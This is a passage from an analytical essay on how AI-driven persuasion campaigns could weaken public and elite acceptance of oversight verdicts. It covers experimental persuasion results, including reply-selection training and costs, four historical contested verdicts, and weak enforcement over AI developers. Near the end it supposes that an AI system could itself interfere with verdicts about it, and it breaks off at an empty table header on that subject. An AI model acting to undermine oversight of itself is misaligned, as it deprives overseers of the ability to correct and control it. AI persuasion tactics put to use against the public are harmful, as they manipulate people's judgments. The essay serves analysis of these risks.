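Personalizing the models' messages with information about a participant, such as their age, politics or reasons for holding a view, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An operator would therefore gain little from knowing each citizen's weaknesses. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interactive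 conversation, which conflicts with the larger British experiments.

Training a model to persuade mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, about the same as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big AI companies would not stop someone determined to contest a verdict from doing the same.

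Two results complicate the finding about information. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction to use facts and found that it lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, although it slightly helped the other models. In the petition study, the same kind of instruction was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. The effects on opinions and on signing were not detectably correlated across models and instructions.

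The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support a petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who did. This could help an overseer, whose supporters already accept the verdict but need a reason to act. A contester needs those supporters to do nothing, and the petition study did not test whether AI can persuade people not to act.

### Little attention and short memories

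Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to an AI, but most people will not spend ten minutes arguing with one about a court case. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI's political influence are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news, that AI will mostly reinforce what people already see and do, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise treats attention as the main limit on AI-generated misinformation.

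Suppose a campaign wants to reduce acceptance of a verdict by 5 percentage points in a country of 60 million adults. If its conversations had an effect of about 20 points, as Chen and colleagues' did on immigration, it would have to talk to roughly a quarter of all adults, or 15 million people. With the smaller effect they found on the minimum wage, it would have to talk to about 22 million.

Funding a large AI persuasion campaign might be easier than finding enough people it can persuade. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that put the cost of persuading one voter by chatbot at $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. At the chatbot rate, persuading 3 million people, or 5% of the adults in this country, would cost $144 million to $225 million, which a government or a very large company could afford. But the same research found that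 traditional methods are currently easier to use on a large scale, and the estimate may not hold for 3 million people, because the most willing listeners would be persuaded first.

Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiments, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but in the contest with human experts, about a seventh of the effect remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and a small part of the effect lasts. A campaign that won over 5% of the public might still have about 2% after a month and less than 1% by the end of the year.

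Some beliefs may fade more slowly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants discussed stories about moral wrongs with a chatbot that was secretly trying to shift their judgments of half the stories. The changes grew over the next two weeks. Two weeks is a short test, but the result suggests that someone contesting a verdict might do better to present it as morally wrong than to dispute its legal reasoning. The fall in belief in conspiracy theories also lasted at least two months.

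Low attention helps the overseer when people ignore a campaign against its verdict, but those people may have ignored the verdict too. If the verdict is an evaluator's little-reported finding about a software company, the few people who look it up might get most of their information from a single AI answer.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also makes two exceptions to its general scepticism. AI could help actors with few resources to produce material and monitor others, and states that control AI development could build their preferred accounts into the models. These states would not need to find an audience, because people would come to the model with their own questions. People might also come back often enough to renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

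### A race between the verdict and the reply

A verdict and a counter-narrative both take time to spread, so the success of a challenge to a verdict depends partly on which spreads faster. The table divides the verdict's path into stages, using cases from earlier sections. Because these cases come from different countries and events, they give only a rough idea of how fast each stage moves.

| Stage | What has to happen | Evidence on speed |
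|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The overseer publishes its verdict | Immediate, usually on a day the overseer chooses |
| Coverage | News organizations report it | The same evening, for the US Supreme Court's rulings of June 2012 |
| Checking | People ask whether the reports are true | About a minute for a reply from Grok, about seven hours for a Community Note |
| Elite reaction | Lawyers, officials and politicians show what they will do | Within days, for Pakistan's lawyers in 2007 |
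| Change in public opinion | People hear the arguments and respond | Measurable within days, for some viewers in 2012 |
| Result of joint action | The powerful party gives way | Two years, in Pakistan |

Convergence happens somewhere in the last three stages, but these cases do not show exactly when. The early stages take hours at most, and AI can speed them up. The later stages depend on people finding out what their colleagues and allies intend to do. A lawyer can read an AI summary of a judgment in a minute but may need a week of meetings to learn whether the rest of the profession will join a boycott.

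The days between the first reports and the elite reaction are therefore the best time to contest a verdict. Many people have heard of the verdict by then, but few know how others will respond. Rival accounts can form just as quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Conspiracy theories about the shooting had already spread widely enough for the researchers to recruit believers and test whether talking with an AI could change their minds.

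Persuasion fades too slowly to protect an overseer over a few days. If officials have a week to decide whether to carry out a forbidden order, a campaign that reaches them in that time works at nearly full strength. If the decision is ten months away, most of the effect will be gone by then unless the contester keeps repeating its arguments, which takes more money and more of people's time.

#### What the contester can do in advance

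A party to a case knows that a verdict is coming and roughly what it might contain. It has read the accusations and heard the arguments, and many regulators must show a company their provisional findings before publishing the final ones. The party can therefore prepare one reply for a total defeat and others for partial defeats, and arrange for politicians to criticise the ruling on the day.

Advance notice may not improve the arguments much. In the contest with human experts, 43 of the debaters returned to practice for two four-hour sessions against the AI that had beaten them without such preparation. They could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they gained only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The time is probably more useful for arranging distribution, since even a good reply has no effect if nobody sees it.

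A contester also has less to prove than the overseer, because it can make many claims and needs only some of them to raise doubts. At the estimated maximum of 22 claims per conversation, with nearly 30% inaccurate, six or seven would be false. If each took half an hour to check, answering a conversation of about nine minutes would take more than three hours. Many conversations would repeat the same claims, so one published answer could address thousands of them. But these conversations are private, and the overseer cannot answer claims it never sees.

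#### What the overseer can do first

An overseer normally speaks first, and it knows what it will say before anyone else does. In the 2012 study of the US Supreme Court, people moved towards the Court's position if they heard only the Court's side, but not if they heard both. Speaking first therefore helps the overseer while its verdict is the only account people have. A contester with a reply ready can get it into the same evening's news, which removes most of the overseer's advantage.

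The overseer can publish, with the verdict, a short explanation that answers the objections it expects. It can usually predict them because the losing party has already argued most of them in the case. If the dispute continues, a court is in a weaker position than an evaluator, because judges traditionally do not argue with critics after giving a judgment.

An overseer that controls the date faces a harder choice. If it announces a verdict shortly before the deadline for compliance, the contester has less time to campaign, but lawyers and officials also have less time to learn whether others will support them. A later deadline helps lawyers and officials organize and gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. But if everyone knows the deadline, the contester can save its money for the last few days and reach people just before they decide.

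The best timing probably depends on who has to act. A few hundred judges who already know one another could agree on a response within days, so an early deadline would suit them. Millions of consumers would need longer, and anyone contesting the verdict would find it harder to reach them all at once.

### Conversions that never happened

A campaign can also succeed because people overestimate its effect. Suppose 70% of the public accept a verdict and are willing to act on it if they think enough others will, and 60% must act for the powerful party that lost to back down. That party runs an AI persuasion campaign that reduces acceptance by five percentage points. The remaining 65% are still more than enough.

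Now suppose these people have read a great deal about persuasive AI and think the campaign converted 20 percentage points of the public. They expect only 50% of the public to act. Each would lose something by joining a failed attempt, so they stay at home, and the party that lost the case gets its way. The campaign converted only five points, but the mistaken belief that it had converted another 15 protected the party from joint action.

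People can easily overestimate fourfold how many minds a chatbot campaign has changed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, chatbots changed the minds of about 20% of the people who talked to them. If an equally effective campaign reaches a quarter of the public, it persuades about 5% of the public. A newspaper reader who remembers that AI "changes one mind in five", but forgets that three quarters of the public never talked to it, will think it persuaded 20%. The third-person effect makes this mistake more likely.

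People rarely have an exact figure in mind, so it helps to allow for uncertainty. The campaign defeats joint action only if it converts more than ten points. Suppose a woman who accepts the verdict will act if she thinks there is at least a 40% chance of success, and that her guess about conversions has a typical error of ten points:

| Her best guess of points converted | Chance that ten or fewer were converted | Her decision |
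|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | Acts |
| 12 | 42% | Acts |
| 20 | 16% | Stays at home |

She can greatly overestimate the campaign's effect and still act. Her willingness drops sharply only when her guess is well above the ten points that would make the attempt fail. In this example, a verdict that 90% of the public accepted would be much safer, because the campaign would have to convert more than 30 points, or seem to. A large majority therefore protects a verdict from exaggerated fears of persuasion as well as from real persuasion.

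These figures assume that the other people who accept the verdict will act. As with the feed readers in the earlier example, correcting her estimate privately would not help if she thought the others still believed the exaggerated figure.

Waiting may not help either. Within ten months the five points of real conversions might shrink to less than one, but the 15 points of imagined ones need not shrink too. If nobody acted before the deadline, people might take this as proof that the campaign had worked, and their expectations of one another could get worse even as opinion recovered almost completely.

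#### Has anyone measured beliefs about others?

The large persuasion experiments mainly measure what participants themselves think, sign, donate to or intend to vote for. They would detect the five points of real conversions in the example but not the 15 points of imaginary ones.

At least one experiment with AI chatbots has estimated how conversations with them affect what people believe about others. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared the effects of an ordinary chatbot and a sycophantic one on a series of decision tasks. The sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between participants who had started out leaning in opposite directions, while the ordinary one, if anything, narrowed it. But the experiment did not test whether people expect others to act on a verdict.

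*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) is about using several AI agents together to influence social norms, which depend partly on what people think others do and approve of. The aim is to encourage helpful behaviour, but someone contesting a ruling could try to use the same kind of influence to discourage people from acting on it.

Testing the worked example directly would need only a small change to the existing designs. Researchers could have a persuasive AI talk to a quarter of a group about a ruling, tell everyone this had happened, and ask the other participants how many minds they thought it had changed. They could then invite everyone to join an action that pays off only if 60% take part and costs them money if it fails. Comparing the guesses with the real number of conversions would show how much of the damage came from persuasion rather than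 the fear of it.

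## Contested verdicts in four countries and periods

Laboratory games can isolate what people expect of one another, but the players have little to lose. In real disputes over a verdict, people have risked their careers, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Four such disputes took place in very different media environments: the desegregation of American schools in the 1950s, the US presidential election of 2020, the attempt to overturn Brazil's election of 2022, and South Korea's martial law crisis of 2024. In each, it matters whether people knew about the verdict, accepted it and expected others to accept it, and what finally enforced it.

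### Little Rock on three networks

In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. By 1957 about four in five American households owned a television, and most had only a few channels. This shared audience was not enough to settle the dispute over the ruling quickly.

Nearly everyone in the South knew what the Court had decided in Brown v. Board of Education. In Gallup's polls, a little over half of Americans approved of the decision, but most white Southerners did not. In March 1956, 101 members of Congress from the former Confederate states signed the Southern Manifesto, which called the decision an abuse of judicial power and commended states that meant to resist it by lawful means. Like the ruling, the manifesto was public. It helped the Court's opponents coordinate, because a governor or school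 board thinking of defiance could see from the signatures that they would not be alone.

The best-known confrontation came in Little Rock, Arkansas, where nine Black students had enrolled at the all-white Central High School. The National Park Service's *Little Rock Central High School* gives the dates. On 2 September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus ordered the state's National Guard to keep the students out, supposedly for their own safety, and on 4 September the soldiers turned them away. A federal judge ruled against this use of the Guard on 20 September. Three days later the students entered the school with a police escort, but a riot broke out and they had to leave by a side entrance. President Eisenhower then took command of the Arkansas Guard and sent 1,200 soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division, who escorted the students into school on 25 September.

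Eisenhower explained his decision on national television. Two days later Faubus also appeared on television and said, "We are now an occupied territory." Viewers could learn from these broadcasts that the Court had ruled, that the president would enforce the ruling and that a governor rejected it. They could also assume that the rest of the country had learned the same things. This common knowledge of the dispute could encourage segregationists as much as the Court's supporters.

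An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this period to argue that fears of a new crisis of truth are overstated. In 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy falsely claimed to have a list of 205 communists in the federal government. An Associated Press reporter put the claim on the newswire, and soon 40% of the public thought McCarthy's charges were good for the country. Journalists who considered him a demagogue felt they had to quote him anyway. He also circulated a faked picture of a rival talking to the head of the American Communist Party. The essay places the campaign against desegregation in the same tradition, since some of its leaders called integration a communist plot. When most people relied on the same few news sources, a counter-narrative that appeared in them could reach almost everybody.

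Little Rock's school board soon asked for permission to postpone desegregation because of the disorder. The Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* in September 1958. All nine justices individually signed the opinion, which declared the federal judiciary "supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution". Faubus responded by closing the city's public high schools for the year, and local voters backed him by more than two to one.

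In Weingast's sovereign game, Black families would be group A and white voters group B. Many white voters wanted segregation, and others had little to gain by opposing it, so publicizing the ruling better would not have given them a reason to help. Closing the schools gave some of them a reason, because it shut out their own children too. In May 1959, after segregationists on the school board had dismissed 44 teachers and other staff, voters removed three of the members responsible. Federal judges struck down the closure law in June, and the schools reopened that August with a few Black students.

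Desegregation took longer elsewhere. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg calculated that a decade after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share had passed 90% by 1972–73, after Congress allowed the federal government to sue school districts and withhold their funding. Gallup had meanwhile found that a growing share of Southerners expected Black and white people to share schools and restaurants one day. But expecting integration eventually would not have made it safer for a white official to comply first. That would have required expecting the neighbours to comply that September.

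### The officials who certified the 2020 election

Joe Biden defeated President Trump in November 2020 by about seven million votes, and by 306 to 232 in the electoral college, which formally chooses the president. An election result limits a powerful person much as a verdict does, because a president who loses has to leave office, though the result doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Trump said the election had been stolen, and courts ruled on that claim many times.

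*Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a review by eight prominent conservatives, counted 64 lawsuits brought by Trump and his allies. It found that they had won only one, which concerned too few votes to change the result in Pennsylvania. Some of the judges who ruled against Trump were his own appointees. But judges heard only 30 of the cases on their merits. They dismissed 20 before that stage, and the plaintiffs withdrew the other 14. Trump's supporters could therefore say, with some truth, that many courts had never examined the evidence.

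Most Republicans did not accept the result of the 2020 presidential election. Weeks after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, about two thirds of Republicans said Biden had not been legitimately elected, according to ABC News' *Republicans' trust in accuracy of US elections jumps after Trump's win*. PolitiFact found the share steady at roughly 70% from spring 2021 to mid-2022, despite recounts and audits that confirmed Biden's victory. In June 2026, half of Republicans and 9% of Democrats still called the election "rigged", according to YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026). The fall from 70% to 50% may partly reflect different question wording, since someone can doubt that a president was legitimately elected without believing the election was rigged.

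Biden took office on schedule anyway. The law divided responsibility for confirming the result among many officials, each with a narrow duty and a fixed date. Michigan's state election board, for example, had two Democrats and two Republicans and needed three votes to certify. One Republican abstained, but the other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify and said the law gave the board no power to refuse. In Georgia, the Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes. Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes when Congress counted them.

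These officials needed courts, other states and eventually the armed forces to treat their decisions as valid, but they did not need most Republicans to agree with them. The legal timetable gave everyone the same dates by which to expect that acceptance. Politicians were still far from united after the attack on the Capitol, when 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject some of the results.

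Two details in the polls suggest that the split in belief had more to do with loyalty to Trump than with feeds. In 2026, 66% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement called the 2020 election rigged, compared with 32% of other Republicans. ABC News also reports that when Trump won in 2024, Republicans became substantially less suspicious of elections, and even of their own local officials. Trump's win is a likelier explanation for that drop than the structure of the media, which hardly changed between the days before the election and the weeks after it.

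Television can also produce this kind of split without personalizing what each viewer sees. In a December 2023 poll, only 30% of people who got their news from Fox News called Biden's election legitimate, according to The Washington Times (2024). People choose Fox partly because of what they already believe, so the figure doesn't show how much the channel changed their minds. But every Fox viewer saw the same programmes and could assume that other viewers had too.

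Disbelief in the 2020 election result had consequences after voters returned Trump to office. On his first day back, in January 2025, he granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack. A small number of officials had been able to carry out the transfer of power in 2021, but punishing those who had tried to stop it depended on who won the next presidential election.

### Brazil's divided public and its court

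Brazil's 2022 election was closer, with Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beating President Jair Bolsonaro by 50.9% to 49.1%. The country votes on electronic machines, and a single body, the Superior Electoral Court, announced the result the same evening. The speaker of the lower house, a Bolsonaro ally, recognized it within hours. Bolsonaro never plainly conceded, and his party asked the electoral court to throw out the votes from most of the machines. The court refused and fined the party's coalition.

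Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases for weeks, calling on the armed forces to intervene. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. They could not hold the buildings unless soldiers joined them, and no units did. The army and air force commanders at the time of the election later testified that they had rejected Bolsonaro's proposals to overturn it. A court convicted the navy's commander of supporting the plot.

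In August 2024 the Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block X, which had refused to remove certain accounts and no longer had a legal representative in Brazil. A panel of five justices upheld the order unanimously, but the public was split nearly in half over it. Most internet providers complied at once. Shortly before the block, Moraes had frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink at first said it would not block X until he released them, but it complied a few days later. X came back online in October after it paid its fines, named a representative and blocked the accounts. Despite the public split, the order was enforced through a few companies that had licences and bank accounts to lose.

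The court issued its most serious verdict on 11 September 2025, when a panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven close allies, including senior military officers, of attempting a coup. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison (International IDEA's *Brazil*, 2025). The judges voted 4–1 and treated the January attack as part of the plot, along with plans to kill Bolsonaro's opponents (Argus Media's *Brazil convicts Bolsonaro of attempted coup*, 2025). Four days before the verdict, tens of thousands of people had marched for Bolsonaro across the country. Many carried American flags and appealed to President Trump, whose administration was using economic pressure against the court (Chatham House's *Bolsonaro is guilty*, 2025).

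Bolsonaro began serving his sentence that November, a break with the past. The law professor Oscar Vilhena Vieira, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Bolsonaro conviction signals Brazil’s democratic resilience*, counts more than ten movements since 1889 that destabilized the constitutional order. The military took part in every one, and nobody involved was punished. Brazilians in 2025 therefore had little precedent for expecting officers to go to prison.

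The conviction hardly changed the division of opinion. In August, 48% of Brazilians had wanted Bolsonaro imprisoned and 46% wanted him free, according to The Journal's *Bolsonaro's political influence in Brazil could endure despite his conviction* (2025). A poll published five days after the verdict put support at about 50%.

#### The son's election

In October 2026 Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, lost the presidential runoff to Lula by 48.21% to 51.79%, and said it was "impossible" to recognize the result (Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026)). He objected that the Supreme Court had extended voting by two hours on election day. Both campaigns had reported that voters were struggling to reach polling stations. Xinhua's *Flavio Bolsonaro declares himself "leader of Brazil" despite election defeat* (2026) cites Brazilian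 media reports that people cast about 34,300 votes in the extra time. Lula won by more than four million votes, so the late votes could not have decided the election.

Flávio left for the United States, although Moraes had ordered him to hand over his passports in a money-laundering investigation. He alleged fraud in an open letter but gave no evidence. Holanda, Portela and colleagues (2026) report in *TSE, partidos e até aliados de Flávio Bolsonaro defendem resultado das urnas* that he had called himself president-elect before backing down, and that even some of his allies defended the count. The Rio Times' *Bolsonaro Allies Split Over His US Flight* (2026) reports that his own party accepted Lula's win.

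His voters were much less willing to accept it. In a November poll, 88.1% of them believed fraud had affected the result (Macia, 2026, *AtlasIntel*). Bahia Notícias' *AtlasIntel* gives further answers from the same poll, and Jornal de Brasília's *61% dizem que eleições foram limpas e justas; 30%, fraudadas, aponta Quaest* (2026) gives another pollster's figures. The table shows them alongside earlier polls.

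| Question put to Brazilians | Poll | For the court or official result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacks of 8 January | Datafolha, January 2023 | 93% opposed them | 3% supported them |
| Did Lula win more votes in 2022? | AtlasIntel, January 2023 | About 56% yes | About 40% no |
| The suspension of X | AtlasIntel, September 2024 | About 48% agreed | About 51% disagreed |
| Should Bolsonaro go to prison? | Datafolha, August 2025 | 48% yes | 46% no |
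| The 2026 election | Quaest, November 2026 | 61% clean and fair | 30% fraudulent |
| The 2026 election | AtlasIntel, November 2026 | 52.7% reflected voters' will | 42.2% fraud affected it |
| The order that Flávio stay in Brazil | AtlasIntel, November 2026 | 48.9% just | 48.0% unjust |
| Should Flávio recognize Lula's win? | AtlasIntel, November 2026 | 55.1% yes | 39.7% no |

In January 2023 about 40% of Brazilians doubted Lula's victory, but only 3% supported the attacks. Doubting a result is clearly different from being willing to overturn it by force. The 2026 poll shows a similar but smaller gap, with 42.2% believing in fraud and 34.6% agreeing with Flávio's letter, so at least 7% of respondents believed the accusation without agreeing with the letter. The two pollsters' figures for fraud differ by 12 points, which is a reason not to rely on small differences.

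Flávio's party had reasons to accept the result that his voters lacked. Brazilians had elected a conservative Congress earlier that month, on the same machines and under the same electoral court. A politician who called the system fraudulent would have cast doubt on colleagues' seats, and perhaps on their own. Lula is not due to be sworn in until 5 January 2027, but Flávio, who rejected the count, is abroad, and his party is not asking anyone to stop the transition.

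### South Korea's night and the months after it

At 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The military's decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and placed the media under military control. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so a vote could serve as a verdict if enough lawmakers got into the building.

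Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung streamed live video for nearly 23 minutes on his way to the Assembly, warning that soldiers might arrest lawmakers and asking people to come. Near the end, the footage showed him climbing over a fence, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. Thousands came. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea democracy and human rights prevail* (2024) describes how they linked hands to keep special forces out and give lawmakers time to vote. Shortly after 1 am, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

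Unlike users of a personalized feed, viewers of the livestream knew that others were watching the same video, and Lee had told them all where to go. Anyone who reached the Assembly could see the crowd directly. This is good evidence that social media can carry a public signal, and it counts against Ova's assumption that social media contains none. But it's hard to say how much the livestream added, because television also covered the events through the night and the military took no immediate steps to enforce its controls on the media.

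Other explanations are at least as plausible. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) emphasizes the country's history of violent repression. In 1980, soldiers enforcing martial law killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. The memory of those killings gave people a strong reason to resist but also a reason to fear resisting, so its net effect on turnout is not obvious from theory. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* credits responsive institutions and civic courage alongside social media. Geography also helped, because about half of the population lives in or around Seoul and could reach the Assembly within an hour or so.

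The soldiers' conduct may have mattered most. They had helicopters, rifles and orders to stop the vote, and unarmed civilians could not have held them off for long if they had used full force. But they hesitated. Some may have doubted that the orders were lawful, and others may not have wanted to attack a crowd in front of cameras.

#### From impeachment to removal

Removing Yoon took four more months. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him until the Constitutional Court could rule. In early January, presidential guards blocked investigators from detaining him. Police warned that they would arrest guards who got in the way, and when investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside. The warning had given each guard a personal reason not to obstruct the warrant and good reason to think the others felt the same.

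On 19 January, after a judge extended Yoon's detention, his supporters broke into the Seoul Western District Court, smashed windows and searched for the judge. Many followed YouTube channels that repeated Yoon's claims of election fraud, and some streamed the attack live. They used the same technology as Lee's audience and also gathered in one place, but they did so to intimidate a court.

Shortly before the Constitutional Court ruled, more than four in ten respondents to the National Barometer Survey, a regular South Korean poll, said they would not accept a decision they disagreed with. That question measures acceptance of a verdict much more directly than the usual question of whether the verdict is right. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon, and television stations carried the announcement live. He moved out of the presidential residence a week later without another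 confrontation. In Gallup Korea's polls, 57% supported his removal just before the ruling, and 69% called the ruling correct the week after.

The increase is larger than the change in Brazil after Bolsonaro's conviction. Brazil's panel split 4–1, and the dissenting judge gave Bolsonaro's supporters a respectable argument that the trial was unfair. South Korea's court ruled unanimously. The earlier experiments on rulings and opinion suggest that people may move towards a court's position more easily if they don't hear a judge argue the opposite. But Gallup asked different questions before and after the ruling, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

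Lee won the presidential election that June. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and another sentenced him to 30 years in June over drone flights into North Korea, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of the martial law cases to reach it (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). In November it confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge because the evidence was too weak (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)). The acquittal counts against the claim that the courts convict Yoon automatically, and may make their other verdicts easier to believe.

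Yoon's party took a long time to break with him. On the first anniversary of martial law, 25 of its more than 100 lawmakers pledged in a statement to sever ties with him (ABC News, 2025).

### Shared media against elite unity

| | Did people know? | Did they accept it? | Did they act as if others would comply? | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1954–59 | Almost everyone | About half the country, few white Southerners | Southern officials expected wide defiance | Federal troops and courts, later federal money |
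| United States, 2020–21 | Almost everyone | Most Democrats, about a third of Republicans | Most officials did | Judges, election officials and Congress |
| Brazil, 2022–26 | Almost everyone | Roughly half to 60% | Most party leaders did | Courts, police and internet providers, with the army staying out |
| South Korea, 2024–25 | Almost everyone | About 60%, later 70% | The crowd did on the night, the guards by mid-January | Lawmakers, a crowd and hesitant soldiers, then police |

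The entries on expectations are inferences from what people did, since the opinion polls asked mainly about respondents' own views. The entries also cover different groups. A county official's guess about a judge can matter as much as a protester's guess about a crowd, though at different moments.

The verdict of the 1950s took the longest to enforce, though it should have been the easiest if shared media were the main influence. The three recent verdicts held, at least at first, in countries where people got their news from many different sources and disagreed about basic facts. Whether people shared news sources and beliefs therefore did not by itself determine whether a verdict held. This doesn't mean fragmentation was harmless. Crowds who believed an election had been stolen attacked the US Capitol and government buildings in Brasília, causing considerable injury and damage.

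Unity among political leaders fits the outcomes better. Southern politicians were almost united against *Brown*, and it stalled. Bolsonaro's allies accepted Lula's victory in 2022 and his son's party did so again in 2026, and both results stood. *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* makes a similar argument about American courts, that the Supreme Court has the last word only where Congress, the president and most of the public will accept its decisions as lawful. Its hypothetical example is a president who defies two Supreme Court orders, one to stop singling out Muslims for screening at the border and another to invade Iran. The article expresses the hope that Congress would remove the president in the first case and support the president in the second.

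But "unity" is an unreliable explanation, because it is easy to call leaders united whenever a verdict holds. South Korea's leaders were divided. Ending martial law required 151 votes, and 172 of the 190 votes in favor came from outside Yoon's party, so the measure would have passed without its support. Impeachment required 200 votes and the opposition had only 192 seats, so at least eight members of Yoon's party had to vote for it. At least 12 of the party's 108 members did. A verdict may depend less on united leaders than on a few people in the right positions who are willing to break with their side.

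Leaders also respond to their voters, so it is difficult to treat elite unity and fragmentation as rival explanations. Ten Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to impeach Trump after the Capitol attack, and only two remained in the House after the 2022 elections. The others had retired or lost to challengers from their own party. Their voters' beliefs about the 2020 election had made it politically risky to side with the courts. If feeds or Fox News strengthened those beliefs, the media contributed to elite disunity. Leaders also influence voters, and Trump was one of the main sources of the claim that his voters believed.

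#### Soldiers, costs and crowds

The conduct of the security forces matches the outcomes most closely. On 4 September 1957 the Arkansas National Guard kept nine students out of Central High School, and by the end of that month it was under orders to protect them. The Guard had a different commander by then, though its members had probably not changed their minds about segregation in three weeks. In Brazil the army and air force commanders refused to join the plot, and in South Korea soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly.

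Officers also have to guess what other officers will do. A general may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or for refusing to join one that succeeds. But generals can telephone each other instead of relying on a feed, so public fragmentation would affect them only indirectly, for instance by convincing them that half the country would welcome a coup. Bolsonaro's supporters were trying to create that impression when they camped outside the barracks.

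The risks of resisting also varied greatly. Black families in Little Rock faced mobs, and white residents who sided with them risked their jobs and friendships. People at the National Assembly stood in front of armed soldiers. Michigan's election officials faced threats, but they had legal backing, and refusing to certify might have led to court action against them. Brazil's internet providers had more to lose by defying the order than by following it. Where the law makes compliance the safer choice for each person individually, a verdict depends much less on common knowledge. This probably explains the X suspension better than Brazilian public opinion does.

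Being able to gather helped whichever side did so, because people could see that they were not alone. Seoul's citizens gathered to defend the Assembly. Crowds in Washington, Brasília and Little Rock, and at the Seoul court, gathered to oppose a verdict or an official result. These crowds failed because the police, soldiers and officials they needed did not join them.

#### What famous cases leave out

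Anyone who chooses four episodes after the event already knows how they ended and can find an explanation that fits. There are also more possible explanations than cases. Little Rock and Seoul differ in their media, century, constitution, army and the subject of the dispute, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

The larger problem is that all four disputes are famous. Almost everyone in each country knew about the verdict, so the cases provide no evidence about fragmentation of exposure. The list would have missed a ruling that reached only a fifth of the public, a regulator's finding that nobody discussed, or a verdict that a court decided not to issue because it expected defiance. In every case, some part of the state also had force available in the end, such as the 101st Airborne or the Seoul police, so none of them shows how an overseer would fare if it had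 to rely entirely on voluntary cooperation.

A better study would start with every ruling against a head of government over a few decades, including the obscure ones, and record how people learned of each before checking whether the government complied. It would also ask officials, while the outcome was still uncertain, what they expected their colleagues to do. The National Barometer Survey asked South Koreans whether they would accept a decision they disliked. One more question would have shown how many of their neighbours they expected to accept it.

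## Verdicts on AI systems and who can contest them

In Little Rock, Brasília and Seoul, the state could eventually send soldiers or police to enforce a verdict. Most bodies that judge AI systems have much weaker means of enforcement. Courts can order a developer to pay damages, and the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But government safety institutes and private evaluators do much of the testing of what the most advanced models can do, and they mostly depend on the developers' consent.

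Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release, according to *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer in Parliament. Yet the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists several gaps in British oversight, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

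An evaluator that finds a company has crossed a limit needs others to act. Governments can pass laws or cancel contracts, cloud suppliers can stop renting it computers, staff can refuse to work on a model, customers can leave, and the public can vote against politicians who do nothing. Most of them would lose something by acting alone. A cloud supplier that drops an AI company, for example, may lose the contract to a competitor.

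For a verdict to have any effect, someone has to detect the problem, the overseer has to announce a finding, and people have to understand it, expect others to act on it, and then act. The operator, and in principle the AI system, could interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | What an operator could do | What an AI system could do for itself |
|---|---|---|
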